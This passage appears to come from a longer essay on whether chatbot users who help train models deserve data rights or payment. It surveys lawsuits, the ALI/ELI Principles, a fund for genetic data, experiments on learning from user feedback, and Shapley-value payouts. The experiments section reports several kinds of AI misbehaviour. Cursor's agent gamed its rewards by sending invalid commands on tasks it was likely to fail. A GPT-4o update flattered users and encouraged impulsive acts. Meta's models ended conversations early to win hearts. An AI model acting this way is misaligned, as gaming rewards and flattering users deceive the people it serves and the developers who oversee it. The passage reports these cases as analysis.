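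If they win, it would be because a company misled them. They would have the same complaint if the contractors had read their chats but OpenAI had trained on none of them. In a similar suit filed in May, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI shared ChatGPT queries with Meta and Google through code on its website (Top Class Actions, 2026). An older suit did concern training, but on 300 billion words that OpenAI had allegedly scraped from the internet (Xie and Poritz, 2023).

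One case does ask for a share in the company. On 13 October 2026, a mother sued OpenAI in federal court in California on behalf of her two children, aged 12 and 16. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) summarises the complaint, which seeks to represent everyone in the United States who accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then used it. The argument runs as follows:

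1. Under California law, a minor can't make certain kinds of contract, including one about personal property that isn't in the minor's immediate possession or control.
2. ChatGPT's terms are such a contract, so they were void from the start, and a child's statement that a parent has agreed doesn't count as consent.
3. OpenAI therefore took the children's data without permission and trained its models on it.
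4. Someone who steals grapes and makes wine owes the owner the value of the wine. OpenAI accordingly owes the children "an equity stake in OpenAI, or the cash value thereof".

The complaint would set each child's stake by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the child supplied. Tokens are easy to count, but their number doesn't measure how much the child's data improved the model.

The step from grapes to wine is the most doubtful, because wine consists almost entirely of grapes, whereas a model also depends on scraped text, engineering and many computer chips. A court could accept that the terms are void and still award the children much less than a stake in the company. It could also reject the second step, since the statute predates chatbots and, according to the complaint, this is the first attempt in California to apply these laws to an AI company. When Bot Mutiny reported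 the case on 14 October, OpenAI had not answered and no court had ruled. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately the same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists children's data among their complaints, though the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety.

Even a complete victory for the children would not help Hanka. Their claim depends on their not having a contract, and she formed one by accepting the terms as an adult.

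### When a user has helped generate data

The *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) sets out, factor by factor, when helping to generate data should give someone rights over that data. In it, the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, two private bodies of judges, lawyers and scholars, try to work out what contributors should get where existing law has no rule. Hanka couldn't sue under it, because it is guidance for courts, legislators and people who draft contracts, and existing law prevails wherever the two conflict.

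The Principles call data co-generated if someone other than the company controlling it helped generate it. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has applied the idea to people who prompt conversational AI. It found that any rights these people have usually depend on terms and conditions, and that rights for communities are especially patchy.

Principle 18 lists four kinds of contribution, in order of weight:

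- being the subject of the information, or owning or operating the thing it describes;
- producing the data by one's own activity, or by using a product one owns or operates;
- collecting or assembling the data in a way that creates something new;
- developing a program or another part of the product that generated it.

Hanka's corrections are about Upper Sorbian, so she is barely their subject, though she would be the subject of questions about her own health. Her best argument is that she produced the sentences by her own activity. She didn't assemble anything new by fixing mistakes as they came up, but she might have if she had compiled a glossary of all the model's errors that year. The company developed the program.

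The extent of a contribution also depends on how direct and specific it was, and on what others contributed. Cohen and Wendehorst, who drafted the Principles, explain that a person's share shrinks as a company strips out identifying details, so the filter that protects Hanka's privacy would weaken her claim. Any fluent speaker could have supplied the same endings, although few people are fluent. Insignificant contributions don't count at all, because otherwise a company might face claims from countless people. This rule probably excludes a single thumbs-down, but a year of typed corrections should be enough.

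Hanka has therefore probably co-generated the record of her corrections. But the Principles exclude "functional data", whose main purpose is to make something work, such as a computer program, and the model's weights seem to fit that description. If so, none of the rights below would give her a copy of the model, though she could still argue about the profits the company made by using her sentences.

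### Whether a right is fair

Under Principle 19, people who co-generated data get a right only if granting it would be fair, which depends on five factors weighed against one another. The factors have no fixed order, and a strong reason for wanting the right can make up for a small contribution.

| Factor in Principle 19 | In Hanka's favour | Against her |
|---|---|---|
| Share in generating the data | She wrote the corrections herself | Other speakers and paid reviewers supplied similar ones |
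| Grounds for the particular right | Strong if she wants to move her chats to another provider | Weak if she wants money |
| Interests of the company and third parties | Her sentences contain none of the company's secrets | Some of her chats name pupils, and the company's rating methods may be secret |
| Imbalance of bargaining power | She couldn't change a word of the terms | She could have refused training or used another chatbot |
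| Public interest | Support for a small language, and competition between chatbots | Costly rights might discourage companies from training on small languages |

Bargaining power is the factor that most favors the user, and it favors every other user too. How the other factors apply depends on which right she claims, so each right needs its own assessment.

### Access, desistance and correction

Under Principle 20, a person may be able to obtain or move co-generated data on five grounds: they need it to use or resell a product, to monitor quality as a supplier, to establish facts, to develop a new product, or to avoid lock-in to one provider. Cohen and Wendehorst illustrate lock-in with a farmer who wants to buy another make of tractor but can't take along years of data about the land. Hanka has a similar problem if her chatbot has stored her corrections and a rival would start without them,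 so she has a good case for a copy of her chats. A Sorbian publisher that had corrected the model and wanted to build its own spelling checker could try the new-product ground, if the checker was more naturally the publisher's business than the chatbot company's.

This right covers access to data, not access to the model. Hanka could get a copy of everything she typed and still have no account on the new version.

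Under Principle 21, a person can require a company to stop using co-generated data only if the use causes them significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, and conflicts with the way they came to contribute. Such a conflict exists, for instance, if the company obtained the data for an entirely different purpose or through an overreaching agreement. Hanka could argue about the purpose, since she wanted worksheets, but she would struggle to show harm. A freelance translator who had corrected the chatbot's drafts and then lost commissions to the improved version would have a better case. Cohen and Wendehorst contrast this approach with the GDPR's emphasis on consent. They start from the freedom to process data and allow objections only where a particular use violates basic fairness.

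Principle 22 covers correction. Suppose a reviewer who knows Czech but not Upper Sorbian marks Hanka's correct dual as a mistake. She could ask the company to fix the record if the error might cause more than insignificant harm and the cost of fixing it wouldn't be disproportionate. The harm may be to someone else, so she could point to the errors the model would introduce into other speakers' letters. This is the closest these Principles come to a voice claim, but it falls well short of one. She can dispute a fact about the dual, but she has no say in which of two acceptable spellings the model prefers or when the company retires the model.

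### An economic share

Under Principle 23, co-generating data doesn't normally entitle anyone to a share of the profits, unless a contract or statute provides for one, or payment forms part of the arrangements for another data right. The principle allows an exception if three conditions are met. The contribution must have been so unusual that nobody else's could replace it, or have required significant effort or expense from the contributor. The company's profits must be exceptionally high. And the contributor must have been unable to bargain effectively for payment at the time.

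Cohen and Wendehorst give two examples. In one, a hospital secretly uses a cancer patient's extremely rare genetic pattern to develop a treatment that earns billions of dollars, and the patient may claim a share. In the other, a carmaker earns billions from services built on data from thousands of drivers. No driver may claim a share, because another driver's data could replace any one driver's, and driving takes no extraordinary effort.

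Hanka's case is closer to the drivers'. Other speakers could have supplied the same corrections, so her contribution wasn't irreplaceable. A year of typing could count as significant effort, which the drivers lacked, but Cohen and Wendehorst set the threshold well above the one for intellectual property. She was in no position to bargain, but her claim fails most clearly on the condition about profits, because they have to come from using the co-generated data. A company may earn hardly anything from better Upper Sorbian even if its chatbot is very profitable.

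Organising the speakers may not solve this. Cohen and Wendehorst write that contributors generally have no right to share in the profits if their data is valuable only in aggregate. That covers the 1,000 speakers whose data was worth €50,000 a year together but nothing individually. The Principles leave open whether a whole population might have collective rights but don't define any.

Their reasons for refusing a general right to payment are mostly practical. Companies would have to measure data flows everywhere, calculate what they owed and pay it out. They would probably raise prices to cover the cost, so customers who generate little data would subsidise those who generate a lot. Children and people short of money would have an incentive to disclose as much as possible. These are good objections to paying each user by the sentence, but they are much weaker against a single annual payment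 to a fund for Sorbian schools, which would not require measuring anyone's data or give anyone a reason to reveal more.

Cohen and Wendehorst also allow for claims on other grounds. They suggest that if consumer law voids the clause that lets a carmaker use a driver's data, the driver may be able to claim for unjust enrichment, which requires the carmaker to give up a benefit it had no right to. The children suing OpenAI make a similar argument. The argument depends on the defect in the contract, so whether they win need not depend on how rare the data is or how large the profits are.

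### Why not let people own their data

A property right looks simpler. If Hanka owned her corrections, the company would need her permission to use them, and she could name a price. In 2017 the European Commission suggested a similar "data producer's right" for the owners and long-term users of connected devices, but it later dropped the idea.

*The argument against property rights in data* (2021), by the European think tank Open Future, bases much of its case on the EU's experience with database rights. In 1996 the EU created a special right for the makers of databases to encourage investment. The Commission's own review in 2005 found that the right had "no proven impact on the production of databases", and a consultation in 2017 again found no proven benefit. The United States had no such right, and its database industry kept growing. The paper adds that companies and machines already produce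 a great deal of data as a by-product, so nobody needs a property right to encourage them to create it.

This evidence shows that ownership didn't make firms that compile databases produce more. It does little to settle whether the people who supplied the entries deserved payment. The argument that people don't need an incentive to contribute is also weaker for deliberate corrections, which take effort, than for ordinary chats, which they would have anyway.

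Open Future's other objection applies more directly. When too many people can veto the use of a resource, it may go unused, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. If each of 1,000 Sorbian speakers owned their corrections, a company would need 1,000 licences and might leave the language out. Several speakers would also have typed the same sentence, and it isn't clear who would own it.

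Ownership wouldn't improve Hanka's bargaining position unless the law also restricted standard contracts. Otherwise, the company would add a sentence to its terms licensing her new property, and she would click "accept" as before. Negotiating together with other users would help more, though antitrust law limits some collective deals. Open Future recommends non-exclusive access rights, which let several parties use the same data, and the Data Act later took a roughly similar approach for connected products.

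### A patient's cells

Courts have faced a similar question about the human body. John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed his spleen. Over the next seven years he travelled there from Seattle to give further samples because he believed his treatment required it. Meanwhile, his doctor developed a cell line from Moore's cells, which the university patented.

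In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that Moore had no property claim to a patented cell line developed from his cells. The judges considered the line legally and factually distinct from the cells taken from his body, and they worried that ownership claims would expose researchers to lawsuits over every sample they used. But they allowed Moore to sue his doctor for failing to disclose a research and financial interest before obtaining his consent.

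The rejection of Moore's property claim carries over to chatbots fairly easily, because a model's weights differ from Hanka's sentences at least as much as the cell line differed from Moore's cells. The duty to disclose carries over less well, because it came from the special trust between doctor and patient, and courts don't generally treat a chatbot company as owing its users that kind of loyalty. Consumer and data protection law may require disclosure anyway. Whichever law imposed the duty, a company that explained its plans clearly would satisfy it without paying anyone.

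Cohen and Wendehorst discuss Moore's case alongside *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute* (2003). Families affected by Canavan disease, a rare inherited disorder, had given researchers tissue, medical information and money to help find the gene. The hospital patented the gene and charged for testing. A federal court in Florida rejected the families' property claim but allowed their unjust enrichment claim to proceed. The parties later settled, so the case established no general right to payment. *Greenberg* is still a better precedent for Hanka than Moore's case, because the families had deliberately helped, as she did when she typed out the right sentence. But the families also paid for some of the research and had a much closer relationship with the researchers.

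### Paying without tracing

The *Texas Law Review* note dismisses individual compensation for training data partly because there are too many people to pay. It discusses an American levy on recording equipment, which collected money from many potential copiers for a fairly small music industry. For AI training, a few companies would instead have to pay millions of people.

The Cali Fund avoids this problem by not paying individual contributors. Countries in the UN's biodiversity convention agreed on its terms in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, and it opened in February 2025. It covers genetic sequences stored in databases, which drug, cosmetics and seed companies can use without contacting anyone in the place where the plant or microbe came from. A product may draw on thousands of sequences, so working out each one's share would be practically impossible.

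Instead, the terms ask larger companies in industries that benefit from such data to pay an indicative 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million at the revenue rate, whichever sequences it had used.

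A similar fund for conversations could support Sorbian schools without anyone having to find Hanka's sentences in the weights. It would also reach people who contributed nothing, such as the boy with dyslexia in her class. But Hanka would have no personal claim on it, and somebody would have to decide how much to give a language with a few tens of thousands of speakers compared with one with millions.

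The Cali Fund spares companies the cost of tracing every source, which removes one of their objections to paying. Its main weakness is that companies don't have to pay unless national law obliges them to, and in the months after the fund opened, they paid in almost nothing.

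## Experiments on how much user interactions improve models

Every claim based on contribution depends on interaction data improving models. If the corrections from Hanka and all the users like her changed nothing, there would be no improvement for the company to reward.

Companies can test whether user conversations improve a model by changing the model and watching how customers respond. Academic researchers rarely have customers, so they mostly train small models on published chat logs and score them on standard tests. In both cases, a new model may beat the old one for several reasons at once. The best tests therefore compare two models whose training differed only in the users' data, but some of the most impressive results come from less controlled comparisons.

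### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Its autocomplete model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has a large record of which suggestions people accept and which they ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains the model on that record in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

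The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out varied suggestions and the company turns programmers' reactions into reward signals. An unwanted suggestion distracts the programmer, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

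0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward makes a suggestion only if the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. The company chooses that threshold. For example, rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise it to 50%. Cursor's real rule also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

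The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, as they appear to be, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. They would reject 487 instead of 700, which would make it easier to concentrate, but the model would not write noticeably more of their code. Cursor doesn't say how it made the comparison or whether the two models differed in other ways.

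This kind of training also needs fresh data, because reactions to an old version concern suggestions that the new version might not make. Cursor therefore releases an updated model, collects reactions to it for the next update, and repeats the cycle every 1.5 to 2 hours. Programmers' reactions from last month have already shaped the weights but are of little use for the next update. A company that trains this way depends heavily on people continuing to use its product, so current users have some collective leverage and former users have almost none.

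In March 2026, Cursor reported results for Composer, its agent for carrying out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar cycle that can produce a new version every five hours from billions of tokens of interaction. They ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users at the same time. With the trained version of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

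An A/B test is better evidence than a comparison with last month's model, because both groups use the product under the same conditions. But Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and the first two gains are small. The gains were also made on a model that could already program. Composer's main training takes place in simulated coding environments. The next version, Composer 2, started from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, according to a statement by Kimi that Willison (2026) reproduced.

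Cursor's engineers also had to fix the agent's rewards. At first they discarded attempts in which it sent a tool an invalid command. The agent then learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts didn't count against it. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the rules. Programmers had supplied useful reactions throughout, but using them to improve the agent required other people's work.

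### Learning from what users write instead

When a user corrects a suggestion instead of just rejecting it, the company learns that the suggestion was bad and also gets a better one. Hanka made a correction when she typed out the right sentence. Programmers constantly correct suggestions because they have to make their code work.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections to train the autocomplete model in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves elsewhere, the system treats the code now between those two sections as the right answer. A second language model trims this to a reasonable length for a suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and personal information.

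The researchers trained on 50,000 of these examples from developers at Tencent Cloud. Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's own staff. The service had over 10,000 daily users who averaged 273 requests each, or at least 2.7 million requests a day, so the training set was equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests.

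These are the largest gains in any of the coding products, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of user interactions. The starting model was trained only on conventional data, and the team kept improving its methods for extracting, filtering and mixing examples throughout the five months. Some of the gains may also come from the skill of the model that trimmed the examples. Dong and colleagues say the trimming didn't alter the logic of the code, but they don't report results for a version trained without it.

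The share of all code written by the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, a much smaller increase than in the acceptance rate. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from showing fewer weak suggestions, as at Cursor. The researchers had deliberately included examples in which the right answer was to suggest nothing.

In a separate test on Python code, Dong and colleagues increased the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The model's output generally moved closer to the reference answers, and the gains hadn't levelled off at 200,000. If that holds more widely, the ten-thousandth contributor can sometimes still improve a model. But code is very varied, and the ten-thousandth person to correct the same dual ending would hardly help.

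### Hearts for a friendlier chatbot

Programmers can run code a model writes to see whether it works, but people who chat about their day have no such check, and their reactions mostly show whether they liked an answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of training on those reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message and leave a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Meta first trained a small model to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts.

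Meta then trained three versions of a larger model. All three received rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), based on paid annotators' judgments. The predicted chance of a heart had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. This is close to the ideal comparison, since the versions differed only in how much the hearts counted. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

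| Version | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The hearts clearly changed the model, since the 28% rise in the aggressive version is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% rise in the moderate version is less certain because Han and colleagues calculated the margin of error as if every prompt were independent, although many came from the same people.

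It is less clear that the hearts improved the model, since both trained models were less helpful than the baseline by the annotators' standard. The tone became more cheerful, and the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the trained models began to end conversations early. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to someone who had typed gibberish.

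Meta chose hearts partly because people who leave more of them on their first day are more likely to be active a week or two later. Users whose share of hearts is ten percentage points higher have 8% higher odds of returning. But the aggressive version raised the overall share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to come back, which a correlation can't show, that would raise the odds by about 0.02%. A contributor who wanted part of the extra profit would have very little evidence to support the claim.

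### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a publicly available model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

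According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

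The usual tests didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier that week, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

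The update also included changes involving memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from user ratings. Still, the episode and Meta's experiment together are strong evidence that chat ratings can change a widely used model, and that people may rate a worse model more highly.

This complicates any reward for useful work. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer in March 2025 may have influenced the update as much as someone who corrected a mistake, but made the model worse. A payment for each rating would reward both equally. The better argument for users is that OpenAI monitored their early usage and feedback after the release, which helped it see within days that something was wrong. Such complaints may be worth more than the ratings used in training.

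### Chat logs with and without the reactions

Academic tests can separate the effect of users' reactions from that of the rest of the training. Most of them use WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The people who had these conversations received free access in return for sharing their logs, so unlike Hanka, they knew what they were exchanging.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted WildChat's messages by type. In about 27%, users retried an earlier request and told the model, directly or indirectly, what had been wrong. Only 1.25% were praise. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used this material in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote a poor answer using the user's complaint and was trained to prefer the rewrite. In the second, the model produced 64 answers to a prompt, and a scoring model picked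 the best and the worst, guided by a summary of what the user had liked before.

For each method, Jin and colleagues also trained a comparison model that did the same work without the complaint or the summary. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, made a similar comparison with two older models, Vicuna and Mistral. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to 20,000 WildChat prompts and trained the older models on those answers. One version used random prompts. Another used prompts that had led to a complaint, which GPT-4o-mini saw before it answered.

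| Test | Before training | Trained without users' reactions | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites: general questions (AlpacaEval) | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Jin and colleagues, scored answers: general questions (AlpacaEval) | 20.9 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites: real users' later chats | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, scored answers: real users' later chats | 32.5 | 47.9 | 51.3 |
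| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna: short questions (MT-Bench) | 6.09 | 6.19 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral: short questions (MT-Bench) | 3.09 | 5.96 | 6.32 |
| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna: long, complex questions (WildBench) | 26.0 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral: long, complex questions (WildBench) | −19.0 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Higher scores are better, and other language models acted as judges in all these tests. The first four rows give the percentage of questions on which the judge preferred the new model's answer to a reference answer.

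Nearly all of the gain in the second row, from 20.9 to 77.9, appears without the users' reactions, though a headline could attribute it to learning from conversations. The reactions made more difference in real users' later chats, where it helps to know what a particular person wants. They hurt performance on the long, complex questions, where Vicuna did worse than before it was trained. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

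The middle column still depends on users because they wrote the prompts, and none of these comparisons measures how much the prompts contributed. A company could pay people to write prompts instead. Jin and colleagues found that users' requests in WildChat were more varied than those in two collections made for training, scoring 0.865 against 0.848 and 0.751, though the first difference is small. Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from only ten, which supports a claim by a broad group more than one by a few heavy users.

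Filtering made an even larger difference. The rewrites gained over 20 points on users' later chats when the researchers used a scoring model to remove poor material, but only about 2.5 without it. The filter also has to remove some responses that users praised. Liu and colleagues found that users often praise a model for giving in to an improper request, so training on praise could teach it to do so again.

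### Does the model learn from users or from a better model?

GPT-4o-mini was a much stronger model than Vicuna, so training on its answers would have improved Vicuna whatever users had said. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a general problem with public logs. They come from a mixture of models, many of them closed, so it is hard to tell how much a model learned from feedback and how much it copied from a stronger system.

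Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, largely avoid the problem by having a model act as its own teacher. Suppose someone asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. The researchers show the model the complaint and calculate how likely it would now be to produce each word of its original answer. The training signal for each word is:

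log(probability after seeing the complaint ÷ probability before)

If the probability of an extra word falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in future. A word that becomes more likely gets a positive signal. If the user just changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing.

The team trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The gains were mostly small. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and the two Olmo models gained about a point each. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at the difficult mathematics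 and coding prompts.

As a check, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B just to imitate the chatbot's replies in the same logs. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Copying the old replies therefore can't explain the gains, which very probably come from the users' follow-ups. This is the best evidence that a model can learn something useful from ordinary conversations without a stronger teacher. It also suggests that one batch of chats improves an already good model by a few points.

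The method relies on the model recognising a good correction. That is easy when a user asks for a shorter answer, but harder when the correction contains something the model hasn't learned. A correction that conflicts with what the model has learned may be valuable new knowledge or a mistake, and the model alone can't distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues call this the signal-or-noise dilemma. For example, a model that has seen little Upper Sorbian might treat Hanka's dual endings as errors because it hasn't learned them. A filter may therefore discard data from the users whose corrections could improve the model most.

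### Polite users and lasting improvement

Most experiments train a model once and then test it. A company that learns from its users trains its model repeatedly, so errors can build up. In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Kongsilp followed very small models through 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. Each model worked through 30 tasks a day for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

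On a simulated shopping site, a model that trained only on verified successes rose from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work improved and then declined. For five of these that also received the user's comments, the average score peaked at 52 around day six and had fallen to 5 after a year.

Kongsilp then had a separate model judge the results from the users' reactions. When the simulated users behaved more like real people, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. In one, a shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying, and the judge recorded a perfect result, so the model learned to repeat the failure. With a stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, four of five runs stayed at 53 to 60 points for two weeks. By day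 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

The results were worse in a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking, and often thanked it sincerely when it hadn't. As a result, 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures, and the larger of the two models fell from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%. When the same model learned from true outcomes instead, it still fell to 13%, perhaps because most of its successes came from one type of task.

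No large company would train a model this way without checking each new version, and Cursor, for example, runs tests before every release. The experiment's users were simulated, and on the shopping site the models learned little more than to complete a purchase. The experiment still helps show whose reactions deserve trust. A programmer finds out whether code runs, and Hanka can see that a dual ending is wrong, but someone who asks about a tax rule may be delighted with a false answer. That person's rating is poor training data even if it is honest and careful.

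### How much of a leading model comes from its users

The experiments support a modest version of the assumption behind contribution claims. Users' data can improve a model, most clearly when people correct its work and can check the result, but the data must be carefully selected, and an apparent improvement sometimes turns out to be harmful. A benefit claim, which would give users a share of what a leading model earns, also requires knowing what share of the model's ability came from them, and none of these studies can establish that.

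These experiments all start from a model that can already write or program. Tencent's team took a published coding model and trained it on another 500 billion tokens of code before using the 50,000 examples from users. Adding user data to a nearly finished model may raise its score by a few points, but that gain doesn't measure how much of the model's overall ability came from users. Without the web text, users would have nothing to correct. Dividing credit even between whole groups therefore depends on a rule for splitting joint effects, and dividing it among individuals is harder still.

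Leading models also combine more sources than these experiments do. OpenAI's 2025 account of its training describes ideal answers written by people or by existing models, followed by rewards for being correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, among other things. OpenAI does not say how much each reward counts. Paid experts can write corrections for subjects that few users understand, and programs can grade mathematics and code without users. Jin and colleagues raised a model's average score on reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 with simulated users. They had to simulate them because they found no public collection of real people correcting complex reasoning.

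A company could get closer to an answer by training two copies of a leading model, one with its users' conversations and one without. That would be very expensive, and the second copy might still be influenced by users. If an older model that had learned from chats wrote some of the example answers used in training, the second copy would pick up part of what users had taught the older model. Hanka's corrections could reach a later model this way even if the company had deleted all her conversations.

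## Calculations of what one person's data is worth

Suppose a company trains its model with and without the corrections of three users, A, B and C, and finds that the corrections together add €10 a year to its earnings. It still has to decide how to divide the €10 among the users. A and B typed identical corrections to the model's use of the Upper Sorbian dual, which are worth €6 to the company whether it has one copy or two. C corrected medical vocabulary, which is worth €4 with or without the other corrections.

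The most obvious measure of a person's data is its marginal contribution, or how much worse the model would be without it. Researchers call this the leave-one-out value. Suppose a company earns €10 using data from A, B and C, and A and B supplied the same data. If A leaves, the company still has B's copy and earns €10, so A's data is worth nothing by this measure, and neither is B's. If C leaves, earnings fall to €6, so C's data is worth €4. If the company pays people these values, it pays out €4 and keeps €6 that it couldn't have earned without A's or B's data. The 1,000 Sorbian speakers whose individual prices came to zero had the same problem.

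Leave-one-out values can also add up to more than the total value of the data. *Valuating User Data in a Human-Centric Data Economy* (Paraschiv and Laoutaris, 2019) describes a hypothetical film service with two users. The first user's ratings alone would produce 12 useful recommendations, the second's alone would produce 15, and both together would produce 28. Removing the first user reduces the total by 13, and removing the second reduces it by 16. These values add up to 29, one more than the number of useful recommendations produced.

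### The Shapley value

Another idea is to pay people for the value their data adds when they join, but then each payment depends on the order in which people join. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle that is worthless until someone completes it. If whoever places the last piece gets the whole reward, nobody wants to start, and everyone hides a piece to place last.

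The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's solution, published in 1953, was to average over every order in which people could have joined. For person *i* among *n* people, the Shapley value is:

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* and *i*) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *P* is the group already present when *i* arrives, *v* is what a group's data is worth, and the sum runs over all *n*! possible orders. Three people can arrive in six orders:

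| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | €6 | €0 | €4 |
| A, C, B | €6 | €0 | €4 |
| B, A, C | €0 | €6 | €4 |
| B, C, A | €0 | €6 | €4 |
| C, A, B | €6 | €0 | €4 |
| C, B, A | €0 | €6 | €4 |
| Average | €3 | €3 | €4 |

A and B get €3 each and C gets €4, which adds up to the full €10. Paraschiv and Laoutaris set out four conditions that only the Shapley value meets. It pays out the whole gain, pays equal amounts to people who contribute equally, and pays nothing to anyone who never adds anything. If the data earns money in two separate ways, each person gets the sum of their shares from both.

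The 1,000 Sorbian speakers are interchangeable, so each would get €50 of the €50,000 that their data earns. This is one possible standard for a fair price where the competitive price is zero. But none of the four conditions concerns effort, consent or need, so someone who thinks pay should depend on effort has no reason to accept the result.

The result also depends on whom the calculation includes. If the company counts as a fourth party, and nobody's data earns anything without it, averaging over the 24 possible orders gives the company €6, C €2, and A and B €1 each. If the people who wrote the web text are equally indispensable and are also included, the users' share shrinks again. Users and companies would argue mostly about whom to include, which the formula doesn't settle.

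A dishonest contributor could also exploit the rule. If A opens a second account and types the same corrections, the company has three identical contributors, who get €2 each. A collects €4, and B's payment falls from €3 to €2.

### Why nobody can calculate it for a chatbot

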